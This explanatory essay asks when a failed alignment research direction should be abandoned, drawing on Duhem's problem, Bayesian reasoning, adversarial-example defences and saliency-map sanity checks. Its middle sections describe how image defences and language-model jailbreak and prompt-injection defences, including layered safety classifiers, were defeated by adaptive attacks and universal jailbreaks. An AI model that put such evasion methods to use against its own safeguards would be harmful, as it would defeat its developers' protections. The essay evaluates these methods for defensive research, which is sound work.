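# When to abandon an alignment research direction after negative results

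## What a negative result can and cannot show

AI alignment research looks for ways to make AI systems do what their developers and users intend, and to check that they do. Many of its findings are negative results, meaning that a method did not do what its inventors claimed or hoped, or did it no better than something simpler. Researchers have broken defences against manipulated inputs, found explanation methods that fail basic checks and lie detectors that stop working on new material, and run oversight experiments that showed no benefit. Some of these findings still hold, but others were overturned when models improved or someone asked the question differently.

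After a failed experiment, a team has to decide whether the idea was at fault or only the attempt. It can lose years of work by persisting with a bad idea, or abandon a good one by quitting too early. *Negative Results in Computer Vision* (Borji, 2017) suggests that computer vision researchers might not have given up so easily on neural networks, the technique behind nearly all current AI, if their analysis had been more rigorous.

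It matters whether an implementation, a method or a research direction failed. An implementation is one attempt, with particular code, settings, data and models. A method is a procedure that many implementations can carry out, and a research direction is a core idea that many methods can pursue. The history of recurrent neural networks, which read a sequence item by item while carrying a memory forward, illustrates the difference. In 1994 Bengio and colleagues described the problem of vanishing gradients, in which the training signal shrinks as it travels back through many steps, so the network cannot learn links between distant items. Debugging could not have fixed this, because the fault lay in the method. The direction survived because theidea of a carried memory could be pursued another way. In 1997 Hochreiter and Schmidhuber redesigned the memory so that the signal persisted, which produced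 the long short-term memory network. Karl, Kemeter and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, count the 1994 finding among the negative results that moved machine learning forward.

### Four kinds of negative result

Researchers often look for an effect and fail to detect one. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested whether large language models (LLMs, the systems behind chatbots) help beginners with the kind of laboratory work needed to build a virus. They randomly assigned 77 novices to use LLMs and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone, for eight weeks. Four people in the LLM group (5.2%) and five in the other (6.6%) completed the core tasks, which is not a significant difference. But there were only nine successes in total, so the ratio of the two rates, 0.79, had a wide 95% confidence interval (0.24 to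 2.62). The data fit a tool that cuts the success rate to a quarter about as well as one that multiplies it by two and a half, so they could hardly settle whether LLMs help. When the researchers pooled all five tasks afterwards, they estimated a 1.4-fold benefit, again with a wide interval (0.74 to 2.62).

Whether such a null finding is informative depends on the minimum detectable effect, the smallest real effect that an experiment would reliably detect. In *Information Aggregation with AI Agents* (2026), a study of how well AI agents pool what they know, strategic prompting produced no significant improvement. In one set of very hard problems, the typical error was 0.69 and the minimum detectable effect was 0.36, so prompting that removed a little over half the error would have shown up. In a somewhat easier set, the typical error was 0.28 and the minimum detectable effect was 0.38, so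 the null finding is uninformative because even prompting that eliminated the error could have gone undetected. Researchers can often lower the minimum detectable effect easily. In a worked example in *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024), drawing ten answers per question from each model instead of one lowers it from 13.2% to 7.5%. Borji describes the outcome of a study with too few participants, no control condition or faulty measurements as "no result" rather than a "negative result".

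A negative result can also come later, when a method has passed its original test and a stronger test refutes the claim. Karl and colleagues cite a review of machine learning models for detecting coronavirus disease or predicting its course, which identified 2,212 studies, scrutinised the 62 most promising, and found no model of any clinical use. Weak tests commonly miss two faults. One is distribution shift, a difference between the data a method was built on and the data it is later used on. For example, a classifier built on one hospital's X-rays may be given quite different images at another. Benchmarks tend to hide this because their test sets are often random samples from the same source as the training data. The other fault is a confounder, a property correlated with the target in the training data that the method may track instead. If every X-ray of a sick patient came from the same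 machine, the classifier may have learned to recognise the machine. A stronger test that exposes either fault refutes the claim about this classifier but leaves open whether one trained on better data would work.

A method can also work and still lose to a baseline, the simplest competing method. Borji recounts that in 2015 a program that found the most similar picture in its collection and reused that picture's caption outperformed the best captioning systems. This is the standard meaning of a negative result in machine learning. In Karl and colleagues' definition, the hypothesis to reject is that a new method predicts no better than existing ones. The comparison matters for interpretability, the attempt to explain a model from the inside. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of the field, finds that the assumption that such understanding makes systems safer is largely untested,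 and asks whether researchers could detect deception or dangerous capabilities just as well without it. Losing to a baseline shows only that a method is less useful for one task. The method may still have found something true about the model, and it may win on a task where the baseline lacks the information it needs.

An impossibility proof is conclusive only within its premises. *The Alignment Trap* (2025) proves that for any countable list of alignment techniques, there is a policy (a complete rule for how a system behaves) that no technique on the list aligns. The proof is a diagonal argument, which constructs the policy by going down the list and building in something that defeats each technique. The theorem leaves open whether ordinary training ever produces such a policy, and a developer needs a technique that works only for the system at hand. *On the Limits of Support-Preserving Alignment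 and Bounded Filtering* (2026), which reviews results of this type, concludes that some failures stem from how researchers formulated the problem rather than from noise in the optimization. More computing power will not help with those failures, but a different formulation might.

Some impossibility results also depend on an unproven assumption. Starting in 1999, complexity theorists derived many results from the exponential time hypothesis, the conjecture that every algorithm for the logic problem 3-SAT needs time that grows exponentially with the number of variables. In October 2026 OpenAI proved the conjecture false. Lance Fortnow pointed out in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), on the blog Computational Complexity, that this does not make its consequences false. One consequence was that the obvious algorithm for finding *k* mutually connected points in a network is essentially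 the best possible. That may still be true, but it now needs a different argument.

### The Duhem problem

All of these except the proofs share a logical difficulty, which the French physicist Pierre Duhem explained in *Physical Theory and Experiment* with a case from optics. F. E. Neumann held that in polarized light the vibrations run parallel to the plane of polarization. Otto Wiener worked out that, if so, two interfering beams should produce a certain pattern of light and dark bands. He ran the experiment, saw no such pattern, and concluded that Neumann was wrong. But Wiener's prediction also depended on other assumptions, including that the brightness of light measures the mean kinetic energy of the vibration. Henri Poincaré showed that one could drop that assumption and keep Neumann's proposition while accepting Wiener's observation.

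Write H for the core idea, A₁ to Aₙ for the auxiliary assumptions (everything else that must hold for the experiment to succeed) and O for the predicted outcome. The reasoning then runs:

- If H and A₁ and … and Aₙ are all true, then O occurs.
- O does not occur.
- So at least one of H, A₁, …, Aₙ is false.

Logic alone can't identify which part of a theory is wrong. Duhem compared a physicist whose theory conflicts with experiment to a doctor. A watchmaker can take a stopped watch apart and examine each wheel, but a doctor can't dissect the patient and has to infer the seat of the illness from symptoms of the whole body.

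In alignment experiments the auxiliary assumptions that most often matter are these:

- Model capability: the idea may need a better model than the one at hand. In the laboratory trial, Hong and colleagues found that LLMs gave usable step-by-step instructions for growing cells but often produced wrong DNA sequences for cloning.
- Data: two researchers, Greene and Wolfe, failed to predict from people's eye movements what task they were doing. Borji repeated the work with a larger dataset and more parameters, and could.
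- Code: a bug can sink a sound idea, and nobody may look for it if the failure seemed likely anyway.
- Metric: by completed tasks, the LLM group in the laboratory trial had no measurable advantage. By the share of people who reached each intermediate step, it was ahead at 21 of 22 steps.
- Evaluator skill: where people use or judge an AI system, their ability is part of the experiment. The novices in the trial had four hours of training with LLMs and struggled to get accurate answers out of them.
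- Compute: a network that fails after ten passes through its training data may succeed after a hundred.

A negative result can always be blamed on bad settings, an unsuitable test problem or faulty code, so sceptics sometimes conclude that such results are worth little. Karl and colleagues reply that the same doubts apply to positive results, where a tiny gain may come from one lucky setting or a hand-picked dataset. Their reply is fair, but the doubts remain, so somebody has to check the auxiliary assumptions one by one. *Rethinking Image Processing for the Age of AI* (2026) argues that a convincing negative result often needs stronger controls than a small improvement does.

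Such checks are possible more often than Duhem allowed. Mayo, in *Duhem's Problem, the Bayesian Way, and Error Statistics*, observes that scientists regularly tackle such problems, and often solve them, by testing the auxiliary hypotheses separately. This approach suits machine learning, where a researcher can plant a known effect in the data and see whether the code finds it, swap the metric, or rerun everything on a stronger model. In these respects the alignment researcher is closer to the watchmaker. But if an idea needs models or tools that nobody has built, no test available today will separate a bad idea from a premature one. Researchers at Google DeepMind have noted how hard it is to tell fundamental flaws from fixable ones.

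Blaming an auxiliary assumption is sometimes right. In the 1840s, Uranus strayed from the path that astronomers had calculated from Newton's theory. They kept the theory, dropped the assumption that they knew all the planets, calculated where another one would have to be, and found Neptune there. Gershman (2019) uses the case to show that added hypotheses can lead to discoveries. Anyone with a telescope could check the Neptune hypothesis, but the same move can also shield a theory from any evidence, which is why Imre Lakatos and other philosophers tried to say when a research programme should be abandoned.

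### How far a failure should move an estimate

Probability theory gives a rough measure of how much blame a failure puts on the idea. Suppose a team thinks an approach as likely as not to be workable, meaning that some version of it would do the job given adequate tools. The prior probability is then 0.5. If the approach is unworkable, an experiment fails with probability 0.98; the remaining 0.02 allows for flukes. If it is workable but the tools are weak, the experiment still fails with probability 0.7. These numbers are illustrative, and nobody has measured them for any real direction. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the approach is workable after one failure is

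(0.5 × 0.7) / (0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.98) = 0.35 / 0.84 ≈ 0.42.

So the failure lowers the team's estimate of the probability that the approach is workable from 0.50 to 0.42, which is little reason to disband. With mature tools, a workable approach might fail only 20% of the time. Using 0.2 instead of 0.7 for that failure rate lowers the estimate to about 0.17.

| What the team observes | Chance of this if workable | Chance of this if unworkable | Probability workable afterwards |
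|---|---|---|---|
| One failure, weak tools | 0.70 | 0.98 | 0.42 |
| One failure, mature tools | 0.20 | 0.98 | 0.17 |
| Three independent failures, weak tools | 0.34 | 0.94 | 0.27 |
| Three failures sharing one flaw, weak tools | 0.70 | 0.98 | 0.42 |

Three independent failures with weak tools still leave a probability of about 0.27 that the idea is sound, and it takes five to push that probability below where a single failure with mature tools would put it. If all three experiments used the same broken metric or the same underpowered model, the second and third were bound to fail like the first whether or not the idea was sound, so they add no evidence and the probability stays at 0.42.

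Real cases will mostly fall between 0.27 and 0.42, because experiments in one field tend to share models, datasets and habits. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) describes a similar danger for safety techniques. For example, many depend on some form of feedback from people or AI systems, and could fail together if judging a task turns out to be not much easier than doing it. A team counting failures should first work out how many separate causes they had.

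With weak tools, success is far more informative than failure. Under the same assumptions, a workable approach succeeds with probability 0.3 and an unworkable one with probability 0.02, so a single success raises the estimated probability that the approach is workable from 0.5 to about 0.94. This increase depends heavily on unworkable approaches rarely appearing to succeed. If confounders or lenient tests make them look successful with probability 0.2, the same success raises the estimate only to 0.6.

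Philosophers disagree about whether this calculation solves Duhem's problem. Mayo argues that it does not, and asks in the paper's subtitle what belief has to do with it. Strevens, in *The Bayesian Treatment of Auxiliary Hypotheses* (2001), thinks the standard version begs the question against those who say the problem has no solution, and offers another Bayesian account. An enthusiast who starts at 0.9 and a sceptic who starts at 0.1 illustrate the worry. After one failure with weak tools, they are at about 0.87 and 0.07, so they disagree almost as much as before.

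The arithmetic does show that a team unsure of its tools should test them next. Suppose the team that started at 0.5 does not know whether its tools were weak or mature, and before the experiment thought either equally likely. One failure then leaves it at about 0.31. If it now tests the tools on a problem with a known answer, it will move to 0.17 if they prove mature or 0.42 if they prove weak, without rerunning the original experiment.

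## Defences against adversarial inputs

An image classifier can label a photograph correctly and then mislabel a copy that looks the same to people. A copy that someone has altered slightly to cause this mistake is called an adversarial example. Biggio, Szegedy and their colleagues described the problem in 2013, and researchers have proposed defences ever since. Every few years a small group re-tests the published defences, so the field has an unusually full record of which ones failed and why.

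Researchers start by fixing a threat model, which states what the attacker knows and may change. The usual one for small colour pictures lets the attacker change each colour value, stored as a whole number from 0 to 255, by at most 8 in either direction. This limit is written as 8/255, and the change is barely visible. In the white-box setting, the attacker also knows the network, its weights and the defence. Researchers score a defence by its robust accuracy, the share of test pictures that the classifier still labels correctly under attack. Real attackers need not respect any such limit, but a classifier that fails within it is unlikely to withstand them.

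### Defences that hid the gradient

To find an adversarial example, the attacker borrows the machinery of training. A network's loss is a number that grows as its answers get worse, and the gradient gives the direction in which the loss changes fastest. Training adjusts the weights to lower the loss. The attacker leaves the weights alone and adjusts the picture to raise it, repeating this step hundreds of times:

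x_new = Proj( x + α · sign(∇ₓ L(x, y)) )

Here x is the picture, y its correct label, L the loss and α a small step size. The sign function keeps only whether each colour value should go up or down, and Proj pulls back any value that has moved more than 8/255 from the original. Such small changes are enough because they add up. A 32-by-32-pixel picture has 3,072 colour values. If moving one of them shifts the score of a wrong label by only 0.002, moving all of them in the right direction shifts it by about 6.

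A defence can block an attacker's gradient-based search without removing the weakness it exploits. Suppose a program rounds every colour value to one of 16 levels before the classifier receives the picture. A tiny change to a pixel then usually has no effect on the output, so the gradient is zero and the attacker has no direction to follow. But pictures that fool the classifier still exist within the permitted range, and an attacker can find them by ignoring the rounding when computing the gradient.

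*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) describes three ways in which defences produce this effect, and how an attacker can get around each. Some defences contain a step without a usable derivative, like the rounding, which the attacker can replace with a smooth approximation. Others add randomness, so that a gradient computed once is misleading, but the attacker can average the gradient over many random draws. A few pass the picture through so many rounds of computation that the gradient shrinks to nothing or explodes, as in the recurrent networks that Bengio and colleagues studied. In that case, the attacker can rewrite the problem to remove the long computation.

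The three researchers then examined nine defences accepted that year at ICLR, a leading machine learning conference, with claims of white-box robustness. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients. The new attacks cut robust accuracy to 0% for four of them, to 5% and 9% for two more, and to 55% for the last. These figures are for each defence alone, although some had been combined with other training. Even in the 55% case, the principle behind the defence gave no protection, and only imperfections in practice limited the attack.

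The designer of a defence has to show that no attack succeeds, because one successful attack is enough to show that the defence can fail. Designers usually offer a failed attack as evidence, which is a null finding, so Duhem's problem applies even though the result favours the defence. The attack may have failed because the network is robust or because the attack was weak.

Some signs of a weak attack are easy to check for. An attacker who may change the picture without limit should succeed every time, since they could swap in a different picture. An attack that takes many small steps should beat one that takes a single large step, and an attacker who knows the network should beat one who doesn't. Random guessing should not find adversarial examples where a gradient-based attack finds none. These checks test the measuring instrument (the attack) separately from the idea behind the defence,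 as Mayo recommends.

Designers of new defences increasingly tested them with adaptive attacks, which are designed with knowledge of the particular defence. Almost none did so in 2017, about a third did in 2018, and nearly all did by 2020. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) nevertheless got past all thirteen defences they selected from three leading conferences. Most of the thirteen added no robustness. Twelve of the thirteen design teams agreed that the attacks worked, and the other did not reply.

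Breaking the defences this time required no new technique. Many designers had tested their defence with an attack that had beaten an earlier one, without adapting it to their own. The designers of one defence, k-Winners-Take-All, set out to destroy gradient information two years after the 2018 study, and one version's robust accuracy fell to 0.16% under attack. Tramèr and colleagues fault the evaluations rather than the ideas. They write that some version of these techniques may well improve robustness, but that a designer who claims this needs to support it with a strong adaptive test.

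### Adversarial training and certified defences

The two defences in the 2018 study that did not hide their gradients were both forms of adversarial training, in which the network trains on adversarial examples until it classifies them correctly. Ordinary training picks the weights θ that give the lowest average loss ℓ over training pictures x with labels y. Madry and colleagues replaced the loss on each picture with the worst loss that an attacker could cause within the limit ε:

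θ* = arg min_θ E_(x,y) [ max_{δ ∈ [−ε, ε]ᴺ} ℓ(x + δ; y; F_θ) ]

E is the average over the training data, F_θ is the network, and δ is the attacker's change, with one number for each of the N colour values. The attacker's problem is the inner maximum, which the step-by-step procedure above solves approximately, and the defender's problem is the outer minimum. In practice, the defender attacks the current network in each round of training and then adjusts the weights so that the same attack does less damage.

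Adversarial training probably survived because it optimises nearly the same quantity that the test measures. Hiding the gradient helps a network little if a many-step attack finds the harmful pictures anyway, so training has to make the network classify them correctly. Madry and colleagues had also run all the checks for a weak attack, and their claim was modest. When Athalye and colleagues attacked the network, it kept a robust accuracy of 47%, which was no worse than its designers had reported.

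The protection from adversarial training depends on the attack used during training. Many designers combined their own defence with adversarial training, and Tramèr and colleagues found that the combination was often less robust than adversarial training alone. If the added defence stops the training attack from finding adversarial examples, the network never learns to resist them.

RobustBench, a public leaderboard, provides later scores for the same approach. It rates models with AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2021) also invite adaptive attacks from outsiders in *RobustBench*, especially where AutoAttack seems to overestimate a model's robustness. In April 2026 the leaderboard gave Madry and colleagues' network a robust accuracy of 44.04% on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small pictures in ten categories. Stronger attacks had lowered the 2018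 figure by only about three points in eight years.

Meanwhile, the approach improved. The best robust accuracy on that list was 59.5% for models published by 2019, 65.9% by 2020, 71.1% by 2023 and 73.7% by 2024, mostly through larger networks and more training data. The top model trained on an extra 300 million synthetic pictures. It also labels 93.68% of unaltered pictures correctly, compared with 87.14% for Madry and colleagues' network.

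Components that other researchers added to these networks have a poorer record. Four RobustBench entries add a component to an adversarially trained network that is also listed, which allows a direct comparison. MeanSparse is an operation inserted after training, and the neural ODE block treats part of the network as a differential equation. CIFAR-100 has 100 categories and is harder.

| Network and addition | Robust accuracy without the addition | With it, under AutoAttack | With it, under the strongest known attack |
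|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet-94-16 and MeanSparse (CIFAR-10) | 73.71% | 75.28% | 73.10% |
| RaWideResNet-70-16 and MeanSparse (CIFAR-10) | 71.07% | 72.08% | 68.94% |
| WideResNet-70-16 and neural ODE block (CIFAR-10) | 66.56% | 71.28% | 64.20% |
| WideResNet-70-16 and MeanSparse (CIFAR-100) | 42.66% | 44.78% | 42.25% |

Each addition seemed to gain one to five points, but a stronger attack then brought each result below that of the original network. For all three MeanSparse models, that attack substituted a smooth approximation, a technique that dates from 2018.

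Robustness also reduces accuracy on ordinary pictures, and papers rarely report by how much. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 186 robust models from the leaderboard with models that had no adversarial training. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the robust models averaged 12.0 points below the best ordinary model, which scores 99.5%. That comparison is unfair to the robust models, because the best ordinary model may have a better design. Against ordinary models of the same or a similar design, the average gap was 7.6 points. On CIFAR-100 it was 17.5 points, or 14.0 counting only exact design matches.

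Robust models are less accurate on unaltered images than ordinary models, though the gap has narrowed over time. The ten most robust CIFAR-10 models trail the best ordinary model by about six percentage points, and the most robust one makes roughly twelve times as many mistakes on unaltered images as that ordinary model. A company that seldom faces attackers might reasonably choose an ordinary model.

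In 2018 Athalye and colleagues noted that others had found adversarial training difficult on ImageNet, a collection of larger and more varied photographs. That objection did not last, as Bunzel counts 30 ImageNet models with an average robust accuracy of 46.7%, though at the smaller limit of 4/255. Athalye and colleagues also cautioned that training against one kind of change gives only limited protection against other kinds. The newest model on the leaderboard dates from 2024, so progress may have stalled or researchers may have moved on.

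Adversarial training comes with no proof, so a cleverer attack could always lower the score. Certified defences remove this doubt by proving that no change within a given limit alters the answer. Cohen and colleagues showed in 2019 how to do this for large networks by randomized smoothing. Take any classifier, add random noise to each colour value, and have it label the noisy copy. Repeat this thousands of times and return the most frequent label. If the noise is Gaussian with standard deviation σ, and the winning label comes up with probability p greater than one half, then no change smaller than

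R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

can make a different label win. Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function, and the size of a change is the square root of the sum of its squared components. The proof works because a slightly altered picture produces almost the same cloud of noisy copies as the original, so the vote can't swing far. (In practice p is an estimate from samples, so the guarantee holds with high confidence rather than certainty.)

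With colour values scaled to run from 0 to 1, σ = 0.5 and p = 0.9, the radius R is 0.64. Changing all 3,072 colour values by 8/255 moves the image a Euclidean distance of about 1.74. For R to cover that distance with the same noise, the winning label would need a probability above 0.9997. Doubling the noise lowers the requirement to about 0.96, but the classifier then has to recognise images that the noise nearly hides.

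Other certificates also reduce accuracy on unaltered pictures. RobustBench lists one network, certified by a different method, with a proven robust accuracy of 32.24%. The best known attack leaves it at 32.64%, so a better attack could lower that by at most 0.4 percentage points. But the network labels only 44.73% of unaltered pictures correctly. Like the impossibility proofs, such a guarantee holds only under its premises, mainly that the attacker stays within the limit on changes to the picture.

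### Language models and layered classifiers

People who attack large language models can write whatever they like. In a jailbreak, a user gets a model to produce material that its developer meant it to refuse. In a prompt injection, someone plants instructions in a web page or email that the model reads while working for somebody else.

Rando, Zhang and colleagues (February 2025), in *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate*, list several obstacles to testing defences for language models. Harm has no formal definition, so researchers often use another language model to judge the output. That judge can be wrong, and a defence that used the same judge to block answers would always get a perfect score. Text consists of separate words, so gradients are much less useful for finding attacks than they are with images, and at the time skilled people still outdid automated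 attacks. Companies also change their models without notice, which makes experiments hard to repeat. The group warned that another decade of work may produce no meaningful progress.

Eight months later, *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) reported on twelve defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections. The original papers had mostly reported attack success rates near zero, but adaptive attacks got past most of the defences more than 90% of the time. Two defences that reword the model's instructions let through as little as 1% of a benchmark's fixed attacks, but more than 95% of adaptive attacks. In a separate contest with over 500 participants, human attackers succeeded in every scenario, while the fixed attacks succeeded in none.

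The evaluation habits of 2020 had not carried over to language models. Most designers of language-model defences had gone back to testing against old lists of known attacks, a practice that Nasr and colleagues judge worse than that of image researchers a decade earlier. In their own tests, Nasr and colleagues gave the attackers ample computing power to find out whether each defence works. They did not measure how much effort it takes to defeat each one.

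Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, built Constitutional Classifiers, which are separate models that screen a main model's inputs and outputs. It trained them on synthetic examples generated from a written list of permitted and forbidden content, mostly about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* describes a trial in which 86% of 10,000 generated jailbreak prompts worked on an unguarded model and 4.4% worked on a guarded one. Human testers also spent an estimated 3,000 hours on an early prototype without finding a universal jailbreak, a single strategy that works on most forbidden questions in a subject. However, the prototype refused too many harmless requests and was expensive to run.

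*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports that longer testing of the earlier type of system revealed 13 serious vulnerabilities over 695,000 attempts by paid testers. Four of these were jailbreaks that answered every target question in substantial detail, and each took an average of 27 hours to find. The new version evaluates each answer together with the question that prompted it. A detector that needs little computation screens every exchange using the main model's activations (the numbers it computes internally), and passes on about one in twenty for closer inspection. The new system refused 0.05% of ordinary traffic, compared with 0.38% for the earlier one.

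In 1,736 hours and about 198,000 attempts, testers found one serious vulnerability in the new system and no universal jailbreak. This is weak evidence of improvement, because the earlier system's rate would have led them to expect only between three and four serious vulnerabilities. If attempts are independent, chance would produce one or none about 12% of the time at that rate. The target questions and payments also changed between rounds. The lower cost and the fewer refusals are better established than the gain in robustness.

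How long a defence holds also depends on who attacks it. Paid testers found no universal jailbreak in an intermediate version, but experts outside the programme found some, using considerable effort and automated tools. According to Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI*, US and UK government testers also built a universal jailbreak that evaded the company's standard detection methods. Anthropic responded by making deeper changes to the safeguards rather than only patching that attack.

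Anthropic has since automated the search. In February 2026 it set a goal of finding jailbreaks at least as well as the combined participants in its bug bounties, which pay outsiders for the vulnerabilities they report. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) reports that the company met the goal on 6 October, after comparing an automated system with the bounties it ran on its biological weapons classifiers between April and September. Radar Digital's *Anthropic outperforms humans in 23 of 24 safety tests* (2026) adds that the system found vulnerabilities within 48 hours.

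This removes one of the obstacles that Rando and colleagues named, the lack of strong automated attacks. A developer who can run such a system before each release no longer has to rely on old lists of prompts. But an attacker may build one too, so 1,736 hours of human effort is weaker evidence of a defence's strength than it was in January. A fair test of the current classifiers would measure how well they resist the automated system after Anthropic has fixed the weaknesses the system found.

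### A failed direction or weak tests

These results may discredit only weakly tested defences, not the whole effort to make neural networks behave on every input an attacker might choose. If so, defences that faced strong tests early should have lasted, and for images they did. Madry and colleagues' network lost three points of accuracy under attack in eight years, while most of the other defences from the same conference lost nearly all of theirs.

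Weak tests explain why so many claims were inflated, but not why robustness is still low when measured properly. After a decade of work, the best classifier still mislabels about a quarter of very small images when an attacker makes barely visible changes, and its robustness has come with lower accuracy on unaltered images. Rando and colleagues consider even this toy problem largely unsolved, and they doubt that a field struggling with a precisely defined problem will do better on a vague one.

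The number of failed defences overstates the evidence against the direction. The seven defences from 2018 shared one flaw, hidden gradients, so together they count for little more than a single failure. The thirteen from 2020 are closer to independent evidence, because Tramèr and colleagues chose them to represent different ideas and no single attack would have beaten them all. The twelve language-model defences used four families of technique, which also suggests more than one cause of failure. But the designers in both later groups tested their defences too weakly, and weak testing allows bad defences to be published whether or not good ones are possible.

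In 2018, a researcher could have decided fairly confidently to abandon gradient hiding and continue with adversarial training. The study had explained why gradient hiding failed, and the explanation also covered future versions of the method. Further work on adversarial training raised robust accuracy by almost 30 points in six years. No defence for language models has yet earned the same confidence. Developers can train a model on known attacks, but without a limit on the attacker, they have no equivalent of the inner maximum to solve and nothing to certify.

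The original aim was a system that no permitted attack could defeat. A classifier that takes 30 hours to get past does not meet that aim, so the layered classifiers pursue a lesser one, which is to make attacks take more work. This aim is respectable in computer security, where even encryption relies on being hard to break. Nasr and colleagues accept this but stress the difference in scale. They argue that a defence that falls to a day's work on rented hardware should not count as secure, whereas breaking good encryption would take more computation than anyone has.

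Supporters of layered defences can reply that jailbreaks can also make a model's answers less accurate. Cunningham and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4 on difficult science questions under two jailbreaks, and its accuracy fell from 74.2% to 49% with one and 32.3% with the other. An answer that gets past the classifiers may therefore be too poor to use. The team cautions, though, that the loss varied considerably between attacks, so someone may find a jailbreak that reduces accuracy less.

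Rando and colleagues anticipated this line of defence and cited the first Constitutional Classifiers paper in discussing it. They grant that layered systems protect users and that newer models may be harder to attack on average, but they see hardly any progress in the worst case and worry that complicated, secret systems are harder for outsiders to test. Less than two years of the decade in their forecast have passed. The classifier results so far are about cost and average performance, so they neither confirm nor refute the forecast.

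Making attacks harder may not be enough, because an expert who spends 30 hours finding a universal jailbreak can publish it for others to use immediately. The developer then has to notice and repair the gap before many people use it. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes one way to notice misuse, in which Claude rates the safety of each conversation immediately after it answers. At a false-positive rate of 1%, these ratings flag 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier flags, and 94% of the most serious ones. Since June 2026 they have also exposed large-scale misuse that other methods had missed. The percentages measure agreement between the two detectors, so they do not count attacks that fool both.

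Nicholas Carlini helped write this paper and all four of the critical ones, which date from 2018 to 2025. Anthropic has similarly adjusted its expectations. In July 2026, it published a draft scale for rating the severity of jailbreaks, which is useful mainly to a developer who expects some of them to succeed (Mitchell, 2026, *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks*).

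## Saliency maps

A saliency map marks the parts of an input that supposedly mattered to a model's output. For an image, the map is usually another image of the same size, brighter where the pixels mattered more. A hospital might use one to check that its X-ray classifier responds to the bone and not to a label in the corner. Most saliency maps come from the gradient of the model's output with respect to the image. Attackers use the same gradient to build adversarial examples.

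In 2018 a simple experiment suggested that some popular saliency methods produced nearly the same map whether or not the network had learned anything. Researchers later found faults in the experiment, but they also found better reasons to distrust the maps.

### How a gradient becomes a map

An image classifier gives each class a score S and answers with the highest-scoring class. The plain gradient map, which Simonyan and colleagues introduced in 2013, consists of the slopes of that score:

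E_grad(x) = ∂S/∂x

For each colour value in the picture x, the slope is the rate at which the score would change if that value changed slightly. One backward pass through the network computes all the slopes. The map then keeps only the largest absolute slope among each pixel's three colours (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024, *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI*).

These maps tend to look noisy, and they miss features whose effect has levelled off. Suppose a score rises from 0 to 1 as a feature grows from 0 to 1, and then stays flat. At a feature value of 2 the slope is zero, although removing the feature would cost the whole score. Integrated Gradients deals with this problem, called saturation, by starting from a baseline picture x̄, often all black, and averaging the slopes along the straight line from there to x:

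E_IG(x) = (x − x̄) × ∫₀¹ [∂S(x̄ + α(x − x̄))/∂x] dα

In the example, the slope is 1 on the first half of the path from 0 to 2 and 0 on the second half. Multiplying the average slope (0.5) by the distance (2) gives 1, the full effect of the feature.

Guided Backpropagation changes the backward pass. Many image networks use ReLU units, which pass on positive numbers and replace negative ones with zero. In an ordinary backward pass, a unit that received a negative number blocks the gradient. Guided Backpropagation also blocks every negative gradient. The resulting map has crisp outlines, but Wang and colleagues point out that it can no longer show evidence against a class.

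GradCAM stops before it reaches the pixels. The last convolutional layer of an image network produces a stack of coarse grids A¹, A² and so on, each recording where some pattern occurs in the picture. GradCAM averages the gradient of the score over each grid to get a weight α_k, and adds up the weighted grids:

E_GradCAM = ReLU( Σ_k α_k Aᵏ )

GradCAM produces a blurry patch over the image region that raised the class score. Guided GradCAM multiplies this patch by the Guided Backpropagation map to recover fine detail.

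### The randomization tests

Nobody knows what the correct saliency map for a real network looks like, so the inventors of these methods compared maps mostly by eye (Chaszczewicz, 2023, *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?*). *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer et al., 2018) proposed two tests that don't need a correct map.

The first test randomizes the network's weights. The researchers compute a map for a trained network, replace the weights of its top layer with random numbers, and compute the map again. They continue downwards one layer at a time until the whole network is random, comparing each new map with the original. In a variant, they randomize only one layer. The weights hold everything the network has learned, so a map that stays the same when they are randomized cannot help find a fault in what the network learned.

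In the second test, the researchers shuffle the labels of the training pictures and train a new network until it has memorized more than 95% of the shuffled labels. This network can only guess the labels of new pictures. The researchers then compare its maps with those of a network trained on the true labels. If a map of a CT scan stays the same when the network is trained on randomly assigned diagnoses, the map explains nothing about how scans relate to diagnoses.

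Adebayo and colleagues ran the weight test on a large ImageNet classifier and on small networks that classify handwritten digits and pictures of clothing. They ran the label test only on the small networks.

| Method | After randomizing the weights | After shuffling the labels |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Map changes | Map changes substantially |
| GradCAM | Map changes | Map changes and becomes more disconnected |
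| Guided Backpropagation | Almost no change | Some change, but most of the digit still lights up |
| Integrated Gradients | Object still visible, but signs scrambled | Digit still visible, but signs change |

The plain gradient and GradCAM passed, while Guided Backpropagation and Guided GradCAM failed. The result for Integrated Gradients depended on whether the researchers kept the plus and minus signs when comparing maps. With the signs, the correlation with the original fell to zero almost as soon as they randomized the top layers. Without them, the maps still looked much like the originals, and the outline of a bird remained visible after they had randomized several blocks of the network.

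The group also ran the same pictures through an edge detector, which highlights sharp transitions in an image without using a classifier or training data. Its output looked strikingly like some of the saliency maps, especially those from Guided Backpropagation. The resemblance was damaging because people had trusted the maps for highlighting sensible things, such as the outline of the bird. An edge detector highlights the same outline even though it cannot explain any network's decision, so a sensible-looking map is no evidence that the method works.

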